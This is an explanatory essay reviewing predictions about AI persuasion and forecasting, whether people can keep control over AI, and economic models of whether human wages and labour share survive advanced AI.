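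Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, and that people should intervene at the step from capability to power. A company can give a system access only to the files it needs, monitor what it does, make its actions reversible and install circuit breakers that stop it when something goes wrong. It can also test the system on small decisions before trusting it with large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of human jobs will consist of controlling AI in these ways and specifying what it should do.

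The obvious objection is that owners will hand over power to AI because doing so is profitable. The essay partly agrees. If a person has to approve every action, the approval becomes a formality or the company loses out to a less careful competitor. But the essay argues that cheaper forms of oversight avoid this problem, and that carelessness is often bad for business. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo got ahead, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence. The essay's counterexample is social media, where companies raced to deploy recommendation algorithms. Neither customers nor regulators stopped them, partly because it was hard to trace any particular harm to the product. Whether people withhold power from AI may therefore depend on how visible its failures are. The essay doesn't cover military AI, where the pressure to delegate could be strongest.

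In a later post in *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) made clear that slow adoption protects jobs better than it protects people from misuse. A bank has to reorganise before it benefits from AI, but an attacker doesn't. Their case for safety depends instead on whether defenders gain more from AI than attackers do, and on how much governments invest in resilience. They complain that governments have been reluctant to do so.

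The original essay describes a world with AI far more advanced than today's, and its authors write that they don't know what comes after that. They add that control would be much easier "especially if superhuman persuasion turns out to be an unfounded concern", since people who are easily persuaded are poor at overseeing AI. Their prediction about persuasion therefore matters for controlling AI as well as for jobs in advertising.

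### A test of persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor made predictions about two tasks at which they thought trained people were already close to the best possible performance. They wrote that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams, and especially when those teams have simple automated tools. They predicted the same for persuading people "to act against their own self-interest". They said they weren't sure how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as limited patience.

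The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically 14 minutes long, with a person or an AI system trying to persuade them, and rated the position again. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

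The human persuaders had strong incentives to do well. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win prizes of up to £1,000. Many later returned for coaching, where they practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

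| Human persuaders | Their effect on agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last lead compares the coached debaters only with the AI in their own experiment. Calculated the same way, the lead before coaching was 6.0 points. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to a person, depending on the person's group.

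The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. These limits also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

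In the fourth experiment, participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for Save the Children, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6% of the bonus and the AI by 21.3%.

The prediction still stands as worded. Changing your mind about a policy requires no sacrifice and may not be against your interest. The donations involved real money, but people often give to charity voluntarily, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already criticised this kind of test for that reason when discussing an earlier study with a £20 bonus. The experiment also did not include teams of people, or people with software to help them. Since the AI won by writing more, a team of debaters with prepared paragraphs might have done much better if the researchers had not disabled copying and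 pasting.

The reasoning behind the prediction has held up less well. Trained, coached and well-paid people performed well below the best possible level in text conversations, and the AI's advantage came from speed, which was expected to matter in few tasks. Most of the opinion change faded, though. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. These studies involved strangers typing to paid volunteers, so a trusted doctor or friend might still be more persuasive than an AI.

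### A test of forecasting

The prediction about forecasting rests on irreducible error, the part of an outcome that nobody could have foreseen. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which squares the difference between the probability they gave and the result, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. If an event really has a 70% chance given everything anyone could know, a forecaster who says 70% will average 0.21, and no amount of intelligence can improve on that. One who says 80% will average 0.22. If trained people are usually that close, AI can improve on their forecasts only slightly.

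Scott Alexander, a writer and co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, replied that there is no reason evolution would have made people the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in their newsletter that they never meant unaided brains. They count tools and training as part of human ability, and said AI might improve both sides of the comparison. That is consistent with the rest of their view, but it could make their prediction impossible to disprove, because a human team allowed to use the best AI forecaster can always match it by copying its answers. The prediction's original wording, which refers to "simple automated tools", is the better test.

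In September 2026, an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, and people came third and fourth. The Cup, run by the online forecasting platform Metaculus, is open to new and experienced forecasters. They answer new topical questions each week, such as whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres.

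The result fits the prediction only loosely, because most entrants were not trained teams and some questions were not geopolitical. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, describes recent tournament results as "more like exhibition results" than the results of strict head-to-head contests.

Metaculus also runs a stricter contest, which Wilson (2026) describes in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. It compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team made up of the ten best AI systems. A negative score means that the AI team did worse:

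| Season | AI team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in the latest season was far too small to distinguish from luck (*p* = 0.935), though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. This contest matches the prediction more closely because it involves trained people working as a team, but its questions also cover a range of subjects.

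So *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a response to the essay, goes too far when it describes the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be. AI has caught up with trained forecasters but has not clearly passed them, which is consistent with the forecasting prediction. If the AI team's score settles near zero over the next few seasons, that would suggest that both sides are close to the irreducible error. If it keeps rising, the professionals had more room for improvement than Narayanan and Kapoor thought. When the contest began in its current form in February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake its professionals by mid-2027.

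Forecasting that an event will happen is also easier to test than forecasting what a decision would cause, which is what someone choosing a policy needs to know. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI systems did significantly worse on "if this, then what?" questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, and nobody had yet shown that they had caught up.

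### Intelligence and survival

Many living things survive with no intelligence at all. Cyanobacteria have existed for more than two billion years, compared with about 300,000 for *Homo sapiens*. Neanderthals had brains as large as ours and died out. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, and natural selection favours large brains only where their benefits outweigh the energy they use.

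The standard counterexample is what people have done to stronger animals. A gorilla could easily kill an unarmed person, yet gorillas' survival now depends on human decisions. Russell calls the prospect of AI putting people in the same position the "gorilla problem". Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo (2018) estimated in *The Biomass Distribution on Earth* that wild mammals make up only about 4% of mammal mass. Nearly all the rest is people and their livestock.

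Bacteria show that a species can survive alongside a far more intelligent one. They survive because they are tiny, numerous and quick to reproduce, and many of them live in places where nobody wants anything else. People have none of these advantages. They reproduce slowly and need land, water and energy that others might want, so gorillas are a closer comparison. Gorillas declined because people cleared their forests for farms and mines and hunted them for meat, not because people hated them.

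But the gorilla example doesn't show that intelligence alone was enough. People overpowered other large animals with weapons, language and cooperation, all of which took generations to develop, as Henrich would stress. Gorillas also never designed people or controlled their food supply, whereas people design AI and run the power stations and chip factories it depends on. An AI system that harmed people today would risk its own supply of electricity and chips. That protection weakens as people hand more of this work over to AI.

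## The case that people keep well-paid work even if AI is better at everything

People will keep running power stations and chip factories only while somebody has a reason to pay them. Some economists and writers think employers would still have a reason even if AI could do all such work better, and that the pay could be good. Comparative advantage alone doesn't establish this, because it implies that there are gains from trade but not how large they are. They also have to explain why AI would stay scarce, or why it would never fully replace a person.

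### Simon's forecast

Herbert Simon, who helped write some of the first AI programs and later won the Nobel prize in economics, made an early version of the argument in a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage corporations. Richard Langlois (2002) quotes the main passages in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*. Simon predicted that in much less than 25 years machines would be technically able to replace people in every function of an organisation, but pointed out that this didn't settle how people would use the machines.

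Simon imagined computers that were a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation. He expected bookkeepers to become a smaller share of employees and stenographers a larger one. Similarly, if computers made investment decisions a hundred times faster than executives but handled employees' grievances only ten times faster, with no difference in quality, the executives would end up handling grievances.

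Simon's predictions about what machines could do were far too early, but his reasoning doesn't depend on the date. A bigger problem is that stenographers almost disappeared from offices because dictation machines and word processors let managers do without them, while offices still employ many bookkeepers. Comparative advantage indicates who should do a task, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will want the task done.

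Simon returned to the subject in his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation*. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Comparative Advantage* credits the book with the claim that people and machines can both be fully employed whatever their relative productivity. The book also contains a model of wages, which the economics blog Digitopoly explains in *an old result on automation and wages* (2019). Making one unit of output takes *a* hours of labour and *b* units of capital. If the unit sells for 1, the wage is *w* and the interest rate is *r*, then

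*wa* + (1 + *r*)*b* = 1.

Suppose a unit of output takes half an hour of labour and 0.4 units of capital, and the interest rate is 5%. The capital costs 0.42 with interest, which leaves 0.58 for the half-hour of labour, or a wage of 1.16 an hour. If better machines cut the capital needed to 0.3, the wage rises to 1.37. If they instead cut the labour needed to 0.4 hours, the wage rises to 1.45. Workers gain either way, because savers will supply more capital at the same interest rate, while the number of workers is fixed.

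Simon allowed that wages could fall in one case, where a new technology needed so much more capital that it made capital scarce and pushed interest rates up sharply. AI that works without people could do this. Suppose it makes a unit with 0.8 units of capital and no labour. At 5% interest that costs 0.84, so investors make a profit and compete for more capital, which raises the interest rate until the profit disappears at 25%. An employer still using the old method then pays 0.50 for capital, and the wage drops from 1.16 to 1. Simon's result covers machines that need workers, so it may not hold for this kind of AI. In a comment on the Digitopoly post, the economist Ben Moll describes a project with Restrepo and Lukasz Rachel that also overturns the result, by assuming that the supply of capital can't expand so freely.

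Simon himself wasn't worried. In a 1966 letter to the *New York Review of Books*, he pointed out that American unemployment was below 4% after half a century of rapid technological progress. He concluded that economic institutions, not technology, determine how many people have jobs, but his evidence came from machines that needed people to run them.

### Smith's argument from scarce compute

Noah Smith argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (first published in March 2024) that most people could still have well-paid jobs even if AI becomes better than people at every task. Many of those jobs could be similar to today's, he argues.

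His reason is that AI needs compute, which is always limited, and people don't. The owners of compute will put it to its most valuable uses, and people will do the remaining work.

In Smith's example, a certain amount of compute can provide either an hour's medical appointment worth $1,000 or electrical engineering worth $2,000. A human doctor's appointment is worth $200. The AI produces $1,000 more by doing the engineering than by seeing the patient. If the doctor sees the patient instead, the two produce $2,200 in total, so the doctor keeps the job even though the AI's appointment would be worth five times as much.

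This depends on the AI's compute being worth more in engineering than in medicine. Suppose companies build more compute and work through the best engineering projects, until the best one left is worth $900. The AI's owner will then have it see patients for any fee over $900. Since the AI's appointment is worth $1,000 to a patient, this leaves the patient up to $100 better off. To compete, the doctor has to charge $100 or less for an appointment worth $200. Once the best remaining project is worth only $800, the AI can leave the patient $200 better off, and the doctor would have to work for nothing.

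The doctor's position is better if she is only slower than the AI. If five of her hours did a patient as much good as one of the AI's, she could charge up to a fifth of the AI's hourly rate.

| Value of the compute's next-best use | Most the doctor can charge an hour if her work is worse | Most she can charge an hour if she is only slower |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $200 | $200 |
| $900 | $100 | $180 |
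| $800 | $0 | $160 |
| $100 | $0 | $20 |

The difference matters because much intellectual work can't be made better by adding hours. For example, ten mediocre proofs don't add up to a correct one. Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur who writes about AI, gives two other examples in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith. He wouldn't want a human surgeon if an AI surgeon had a higher success rate, and he wouldn't expect a company to trust a person with a delivery van if AI drove more safely. A lower price can make up for worse work, but only if AI is expensive enough, as the table shows.

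Smith also expects pay to rise as society gets richer. If income per person reached $10 million a year, he writes, rich people would readily pay $2,000 to see a doctor. Reaching that income from today's American figure of about $85,000 would take 50 years at 10% annual growth or 26 years at 20%. But a patient who could afford the $2,000 would pay it only if the AI were too expensive to use instead, or if she preferred a person.

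### What Smith concedes

Smith's headline overstates his argument. When he reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he complained that most people thought he was promising good jobs no matter how capable AI became. He had claimed only that this was possible, for example if AI faced limits that don't apply to people.

Energy and land are not limits of that kind, because people need them too. Smith accepts that if owners could turn unlimited energy into compute, they might outbid people for fuel and even food, much as motor vehicles displaced horses. In 2024 he thought governments would probably step in before that happened. In the 2026 repost he gives the point more prominence and recommends laws to stop data centres taking too much of the energy and land that people need, though not necessarily the hard cap proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders.

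Newman objects that this changes the argument. Smith started from an economic principle but ended up relying on a political expectation, perhaps a reasonable one, that governments will not let people starve.

Smith has other worries even if the jobs survive. Doctors and hairdressers might get a 10% pay rise while a few owners of AI become quadrillionaires. Comparative advantage could also shift faster than people can retrain. For example, medicine might go to AI for ten years and then back to people once the compute was more valuable elsewhere, but by then the medical schools would have closed. AI might also own itself one day, and its profits would then no longer go to people.

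He also discusses a formal model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages fall suddenly when machines take over the last task that only people could do. He interprets the model to mean that people still have work after that, but no longer earn a large premium for their scarce skills.

### Tabarrok and imperfect substitutes

Maxwell Tabarrok, an economics writer, argues that engines could replace everything horses were used for, whereas AI and people are imperfect substitutes, so each makes the other more productive. He adds that people, unlike horses, can use new tools. People also own the AI, so he expects them to spend some of the income from it on things that other people make.

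A textbook formula shows how much this could matter. Let *A* be the amount of AI labour and *H* the amount of human labour. If the two are perfect substitutes, output is *A* + *H*, and an extra unit of human labour always adds 1, however much AI there is. If they are imperfect substitutes, output might instead be

(√*A* + √*H*)<sup>2</sup>.

With one unit of human labour, the wage is then 1 + √*A*. It rises from 2 to 11 when AI labour grows from 1 unit to 100, and to 101 when it reaches 10,000. (People's share of output falls from half to 1% over the same range, so they get richer while AI's owners get richer much faster.)

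The formula assumes that AI remains an equally imperfect substitute for people however good it gets. That is hard to reconcile with AI that improves itself until it can do every job better. If a customer can't tell whether a person or an AI wrote a report, the two are close to perfect substitutes for that purpose, even if they work differently. Tabarrok's argument is stronger when AI still lacks some human skills or when buyers care who did the work.

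Tabarrok also points to history. Over three centuries, population growth and better transport and communications put the average worker in competition with many millions more people, including large numbers who were better at everything. Less skilled workers remained employable and their incomes rose a great deal, because the most able people had more valuable work to do than work on an assembly line.

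This is good evidence that competition from more able people doesn't have to lower wages. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the supply of talented people grew slowly and their labour never became cheap. Tabarrok accepts that higher wages are not guaranteed.

### Where the human advantage would lie

In 1960 Simon thought people had their greatest comparative advantage in flexible problem-solving, in using their senses and hands, and in walking over rough ground. He expected them to lose the advantage in problem-solving first, perhaps within ten years, because machines were much further from replacing eyes, hands and legs. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei similarly expected people to keep an advantage in the physical world for a significant time. These forecasts offer little reassurance to novelists or mathematicians, whose work depends little on physical skill.

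Langlois was more hopeful about work that requires judgement. He argued that it would usually be cheaper to build narrow machines and simplify their surroundings than to build flexible ones. Railway companies, for example, laid tracks instead of designing an engine that could climb. People would handle whatever was too irregular for the machines, as professors do when they turn an essay into a grade, or doctors when they turn symptoms into a diagnosis.

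Language models have weakened this argument. The same model can grade an essay and suggest a diagnosis, and its developer can spread the cost of training it over thousands of other uses. As a result, a flexible model is now often cheaper than a specialized one.

Checking what AI produces is a more promising candidate for intellectual work that stays well paid. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that AI keeps getting cheaper at any work whose results can be measured, while checking that work still depends on people's limited time and experience. Checking then becomes the scarce part of the job, and people who do it well can charge more.

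Checking AI's work may employ fewer people than doing the work did. Suppose a report used to take an analyst ten hours, and an expert needs one hour to check an AI's version. One expert can now produce as many reports as ten analysts did, so employment stays the same only if customers want ten times as many reports. The paper itself describes threats to the experts' position. Their corrections can teach AI to do the checking, and companies that stop hiring beginners will have fewer experts later. A company may also skip the check, because it keeps the money it saves while other people bear some of the harm.

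Responsibility could keep people in well-paid work even if they aren't better than AI at anything. A law can require an engineer to sign off a bridge, and a court can't fine or imprison a piece of software. But governments can change such laws, and courts can hold a company liable for its AI as they do for its other products. If the engineer can no longer judge the design, the signature is a form of insurance, which a large company can provide more easily than an individual.

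Even where people have an advantage at one step of a job, they may not get to do it. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), a theoretical paper on how firms divide work between people and AI, proves that the steps around it can lead a firm to give that step to AI, because handing work back and forth takes time.

Suppose a job consists of collecting figures, choosing which ones matter and writing them up. A person needs an hour to collect the figures, 5 minutes to choose and an hour to write. AI collects and writes almost instantly and without mistakes, but it chooses the right figures only 80% of the time. Whenever the AI finishes a stretch of work, somebody has to spend 10 minutes checking it, and the AI has to redo that stretch if the check finds a mistake.

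For choosing the figures alone, the person is the better option because they take 5 minutes, while the AI needs an average of 1.25 attempts, which take 12.5 minutes to check. But a person who does this step must also check the figures beforehand and the write-up afterwards, which brings the total to 25 minutes. If the AI does all three steps, the person checks only at the end, which takes 12.5 minutes on average. The AI would still be the better choice if it picked the right figures only half the time.

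Newman made the related point that even free human labour may not be worth using if AI can finish the work before a customer has described it to a person. Both arguments apply most strongly to short steps in the middle of a larger job, because somebody who takes on a whole project has fewer handovers.

### Whether copying AI removes the advantage

The main objection to Smith's argument is that employers can add AI workers much more easily than human ones. Copying the software costs almost nothing, so the number of AI workers is limited by how much compute employers can build. In the earlier example of designs and editing, the AI's owner would pay a person up to 5 designs an hour because the AI had only 10 hours. Suppose the owner can run a second copy for another 10 hours at a cost of 4 designs. The second copy can edit the 500 pages that take the person 10 hours in 5 hours, at a cost of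 2 designs, so the owner will pay the person no more than 0.2 designs an hour. The person can make 1 design an hour alone, so the trade stops.

Newman put this objection to Smith in *Conversation with Noah Smith*, an email exchange from March 2024. He accepted that compute is limited in the short term, but asked why, over a longer period, anyone who cared only about output would spend resources on feeding and housing human workers instead of building more chip factories.

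Smith answered that it depends on whether something other than energy limits the supply of compute, and suggested that chip-making might. He cited Rock's law, by which the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. But the relevant cost is the cost per unit of compute. If a new factory's output of compute doubles every two years, then over eight years its cost quadruples and its output grows 16-fold, so each unit costs a quarter as much. Newman also pointed out that if the newest kind of factory became unaffordable, companies could keep building the previous kind, and Smith agreed.

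Smith added another reply to *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* after readers told him he was underestimating how cheap compute would get. He argues that more AI makes society richer, and a richer society wants more from AI. The most valuable uses of AI then become even more valuable, which raises the opportunity cost of using it for anything else. He concludes that this cost rises "without limit", so no amount of compute can make comparative advantage irrelevant.

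He is right that compute will have an opportunity cost as long as somebody has an unmet use for it, and that people will want much more of it as they get richer. But that doesn't mean the opportunity cost will rise. An employer deciding whether to replace a doctor with AI only has to outbid the least valuable use that is still getting compute, not the most valuable one in the world. As supply grows, owners give compute to less valuable uses too.

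The price of compute rises only if spending on it grows faster than the amount available. Suppose the world spends a fifth of its income on compute, and income then grows tenfold while compute grows a hundredfold. If the fraction spent stays the same, each unit sells for a tenth of its old price. Even if people spent their entire income on compute, the price would halve. Similarly, people buy vastly more ordinary computing than they did in 1960, at a tiny fraction of the price per calculation. Better software can also reduce the compute needed to replace an hour of a person's work, which lowers the wage ceiling even if the price of compute stays the same.

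Smith's reply is more convincing over a shorter period. Chip factories and power stations take years to build. If demand for compute grows faster than companies can add capacity, compute could become more expensive for a while, and people could earn more by doing work that AI would otherwise use compute to do.

Amodei's 2024 essay also separated the short run from the long run. As long as AI can do only 90% of a job, he expected the remaining 10% to make people more productive and better paid. He thought comparative advantage might protect them for a little while after AI could do everything, if AI remained expensive for some tasks or used different resources from people. Eventually, though, he expected AI to become so capable and cheap that this protection would end.

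By the end of their emails, Smith and Newman agreed on most of the economics. If there is a natural limit on how much AI the world can run, people should have plenty of work. Governments could get the same result by limiting the electricity that data centres use, or they could make jobs less necessary by sharing out wealth, for example from nationalised natural resources. If none of this happens, many people could become poor, though Smith added that this would also require AI to replace every human skill. Newman didn't expect a natural limit.

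A legal limit would protect wages by keeping compute expensive, but some of the loss would fall on customers. In Smith's example, the doctor can still charge up to $200 only because her patient gets an appointment worth $200. With more compute, the patient could have afforded the one worth $1,000.

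## The case that people keep an advantage but lose wages or income share

AI can reduce workers' wages or their share of national income, and the two are easy to confuse. If a country's output grows from 100 to 10,000 while its total wages grow from 60 to 120, workers earn twice as much as before, but the labour share, the part of national income paid as wages, falls from 60% to 1.2%. In almost every economic model of full automation, the labour share falls a long way. Wages end up higher than before in some of these models and too low to live on in others. People can still have a comparative advantage whichever of these outcomes occurs.

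### Adding people and compute

Restrepo's model starts with a simple formula for how much of any kind of work gets done:

*X* = *L* + *Q*/*α*.

Here *L* is the hours people work, *Q* is the compute used for the same work, and *α* is the compute needed to replace one hour of human work. If replacing an hour of translation takes 100 units of compute, then 5 hours of human work and 300 units of compute produce as much translation as 8 hours of human work.

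Restrepo assumes that *α* eventually becomes finite for every kind of work, which is his definition of AGI, and that total compute keeps growing without limit. He accepts that a therapist's human touch may be hard to replicate, but he treats this as a reason for *α* to be high, not infinite. Given enough compute, an AI therapist that knew its patient perfectly, never got tired and was available at any hour might make up for lacking that touch.

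He then divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work must expand, or become ever more expensive, if the economy is to keep growing. His examples include producing food and energy, advancing science, making decisions and defending the country. Supplementary work can stay fixed in quantity while everything else grows, without its price rising indefinitely. He suggests literature, arts and crafts, design, hospitality, the work of judges and possibly academic economics. These examples are guesses, because the boundary depends on what people in the future want and need.

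AI eventually takes on all the bottleneck work. Suppose AI did everything except one bottleneck task, wiring buildings, which was left to a fixed number of electricians. As compute grew, the output of everything else would grow but the amount of wiring would not. An extra hour of wiring would therefore become more valuable, until it was worth more than the compute needed to do the same work. The owners of compute would then start using AI for wiring too. The electricians could carry on, but they would no longer be the only ones doing it.

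Supplementary work, which is inessential to growth, may never become valuable enough to automate, so people might keep some of it to themselves. This would help novelists and designers only if their work takes a lot of compute to replicate. Language models already produce prose with very little compute, so writing could be automated even if it is inessential to growth.

### Why this doesn't contradict Ricardo

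AI may still do some of the bottleneck work in which people have a comparative advantage. In the earlier example of designs and pages, the AI kept doing some editing.

Now suppose the AI has 10,000 hours instead of 10, and customers want 10 edited pages with every design. The person still edits for all 10 of their hours and produces 500 pages. Customers want about 500,000, so the AI has to edit nearly all of them, even though the person still has the comparative advantage in editing.

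The AI's size also determines the price. It can always make one more design by editing 10 fewer pages, so 10 pages trade for one design. The person's 50 pages an hour are therefore worth 5 designs, the highest wage the earlier example allowed. In textbook trade theory, a small country likewise trades with a very large one at the large country's prices. So if the owners of AI compete with one another, the person receives the full value of the AI time they save.

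### The wage ceiling

The value of a person's work can fall as AI gets cheaper. If an hour of their editing replaces half an hour of AI time, and AI time costs $10 an hour, no employer needs to pay them more than $5 an hour. If AI time costs $1 an hour, that maximum is $0.50. Someone who needs $2 an hour to cover their living costs can't survive on that, even though they still have a comparative advantage and both sides gain from every trade.

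The ceiling also falls if the AI gets faster. Once it edits 500 pages an hour or more, an hour of the person's work saves the AI only six minutes, whether that work is editing or design.

| Price of an hour of AI time | Wage ceiling if the AI edits 100 pages an hour | Wage ceiling if it edits 500 or more |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $5.00 | $1.00 |
| $4 | $2.00 | $0.40 |
| $1 | $0.50 | $0.10 |

In Restrepo's general result, too, people do best by choosing the work that saves the most compute, and their wage approaches the value of that compute. When only people do some supplementary work, they earn less than that value, because otherwise employers would save money by using AI. Such a job may be secure and enjoyable, but Restrepo finds that its pay can't keep rising forever.

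Whether $0.50 is too little to live on depends on other prices. If AI makes nearly everything, cheaper AI time should also make goods cheaper, and the cost of living might drop from $2 to $0.20. In Restrepo's model, the price of compute measured in goods stops falling at a positive level, because an extra unit of compute always adds the same amount of output. Wages measured in goods then level off too. The low wages in the table are dangerous only if people need something that AI can't make cheaper, such as land to grow food on.

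### How far the labour share could fall

Even if wages hold up, they become a smaller and smaller part of national income. Restrepo shows that once AI does all the bottleneck work, the labour share can't be larger than

*H* / (*Q* + *H*),

where *Q* is now the economy's total compute and *H* is the compute needed to replace everybody's work. If *Q* keeps growing and *H* doesn't, the fraction approaches zero.

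His estimates of computing power give a rough idea of the scale. Suppose that there are 8 billion people and that replacing each of them takes 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second, the low end of his main range for a human brain. Then *H* is 8 × 10<sup>25</sup>. For the limit on the labour share to fall to 10%, total compute has to be nine times *H*, or about 7 × 10<sup>26</sup>. That is roughly 700,000 times the 10<sup>21</sup> that he gives for today's computers. How long this would take depends mostly on how fast compute grows:

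| Growth of total compute | Years until the limit is 10%, with 10<sup>16</sup> operations per person | Years with 10<sup>18</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 19 | 26 |
| Doubles every two years | 39 | 52 |
| Grows 10% a year | about 140 | about 190 |

A 100-fold error in the estimate for the brain matters less than an error in the growth rate. But the brain may be a poor guide to how much compute AI needs. If better software lets AI replace a person using 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, the limit falls to 10% after only 7,200-fold growth in compute, or about 13 doublings.

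Once the labour share had fallen to 10%, output would drop by only about 5% if half of all workers stopped working. Restrepo points out that today's economy would collapse if that happened, and this contrast gives his study its title, *We Won't be Missed*. He worries about what this would mean for people who get their sense of purpose from being needed.

### Whether workers would be better off than before

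Restrepo also proves that total wages after AGI can't be lower than in an economy without AI. He imagines moving 1% of all workers, with the same mix of skills as the rest, to a zone where nobody uses AI. They could work exactly as people did before AI, so they would produce 1% of what the old economy produced. If they had been adding less than that to the AI economy, moving them would increase total output. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so they must have been adding at least that much, and competition means that their wages match what they add.

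The proof covers workers as a group, so some individuals can still lose. It also requires that people and compute are the only scarce inputs. If the zone needs farmland or electricity, it has to compete for them with the AI economy, and the old way of working may no longer be affordable. Restrepo accepts this, but replies that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that even if it didn't, the sum of wages and income from land and other scarce resources would still rise. That sum could rise while wages fall, so people who own none of those resources could still be worse off.

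Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian raise another problem in their *Discussion* (2025), a published response to Restrepo. The theorem starts from an economy with no automation, so it doesn't establish that workers would gain by going from today's partly automated economy to a fully automated one. The three economists cite historical evidence that wages fall when machines mostly take over the tasks that require workers' greatest expertise.

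A model by Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, shows how large this difference could be. Workers and machines carry out a range of tasks, and each task makes the others more valuable. Machines can do the simpler tasks, while people have to do the rest. The starting values have machines able to do about 61% of tasks and workers receiving 66% of income. With those values and a fixed amount of machinery, the model's formula gives the following wages:

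| Share of tasks that machines can do | Wage |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 |
| 30% | 0.94 |
| 61% (the starting point) | 1.40 |
| 80% | 0.62 |
| 82% or more | 0.50 |

Automation raises wages at first because machines do the simpler tasks and people concentrate on the others, which become more valuable. Beyond a certain point, too many people compete for the remaining tasks. At 82% automation, some of them have to go back to tasks that machines can also do. Wages then collapse, even though automation is incomplete, because an hour of labour is worth no more than the machinery that would replace it.

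The first and last wages in the table are the same, which is consistent with Restrepo's theorem that full automation leaves workers no worse off than no automation. But both are nearly two thirds below the wage at the starting point. Workers today earn a premium because machines can't do some of the work that the economy needs, and they would lose that premium under full automation.

More machinery can delay or prevent the collapse as long as some tasks remain beyond AI. Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation, which makes labour less scarce, and investment, which makes it scarcer. On their numbers, wages can rise indefinitely if AI takes over less than 18% of the remaining tasks each year, though above 9% they rise more slowly than output. Their simulations cover four cases:

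- **Business as usual.** AI takes over 1% of the remaining tasks each year. Output grows by about 2% a year and wages grow roughly in line with it.
- **AGI in 20 years.** Wages rise slightly and then collapse before AI can do every task. Output eventually grows by 18% a year.
- **AGI in five years.** The collapse comes after about three years.
- **A burst of automation followed by slow progress.** Wages collapse but start to recover around the ninth year, once there is enough new machinery to make people scarce again.

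In both AGI cases, no amount of saving prevents wages from collapsing. The results also depend on everyone having the same skills. When Korinek and Suh let skills vary, a shrinking group of workers who can do work that AI can't may earn more and more, while everyone else's pay falls to the cost of using machines for the same work.

Restrepo also finds that pay drops when AI learns the last task that required a particular skill, if software had been holding automation back and there is already enough compute to use the breakthrough widely. If a shortage of compute had been holding automation back, wages adjust gradually and total wages rise throughout.

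### How wages could fall below subsistence

Losing a scarcity premium hurts workers, but it doesn't by itself push wages towards zero. In the models where wages fall that far, AI workers keep getting cheaper or compete with people for something in fixed supply.

The economist Robin Hanson gave an early model of this kind in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001). In it, computers are at first expensive and do only a few jobs, so they make people more productive and wages rise. Later they become cheap enough to do a person's job, and wages fall along with the price of computers.

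Wages fall with computer prices because investors will keep buying machine workers until the wage only just covers the yearly cost of owning one. Suppose a machine costs $100,000, the interest rate is 10% and computer prices halve every two years. Initially, the owner loses about $35,000 a year from the falling price and another $10,000 in interest, so the machine has to earn about $45,000 a year. That is also the most a person can earn in the same job. Two years later, a new machine costs $50,000 and the wage has halved. After ten years, the wage is about $1,400 a year.

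Hanson wrote that wages might well fall below what people need to survive, if machines needed less. Under assumptions he considered cautious, economic growth would meanwhile rise from 4.3% a year to 45%. But he added that wages could keep rising if people insisted on having some services performed by other people, and that people without good wages could still be rich if they owned a constant share of the capital.

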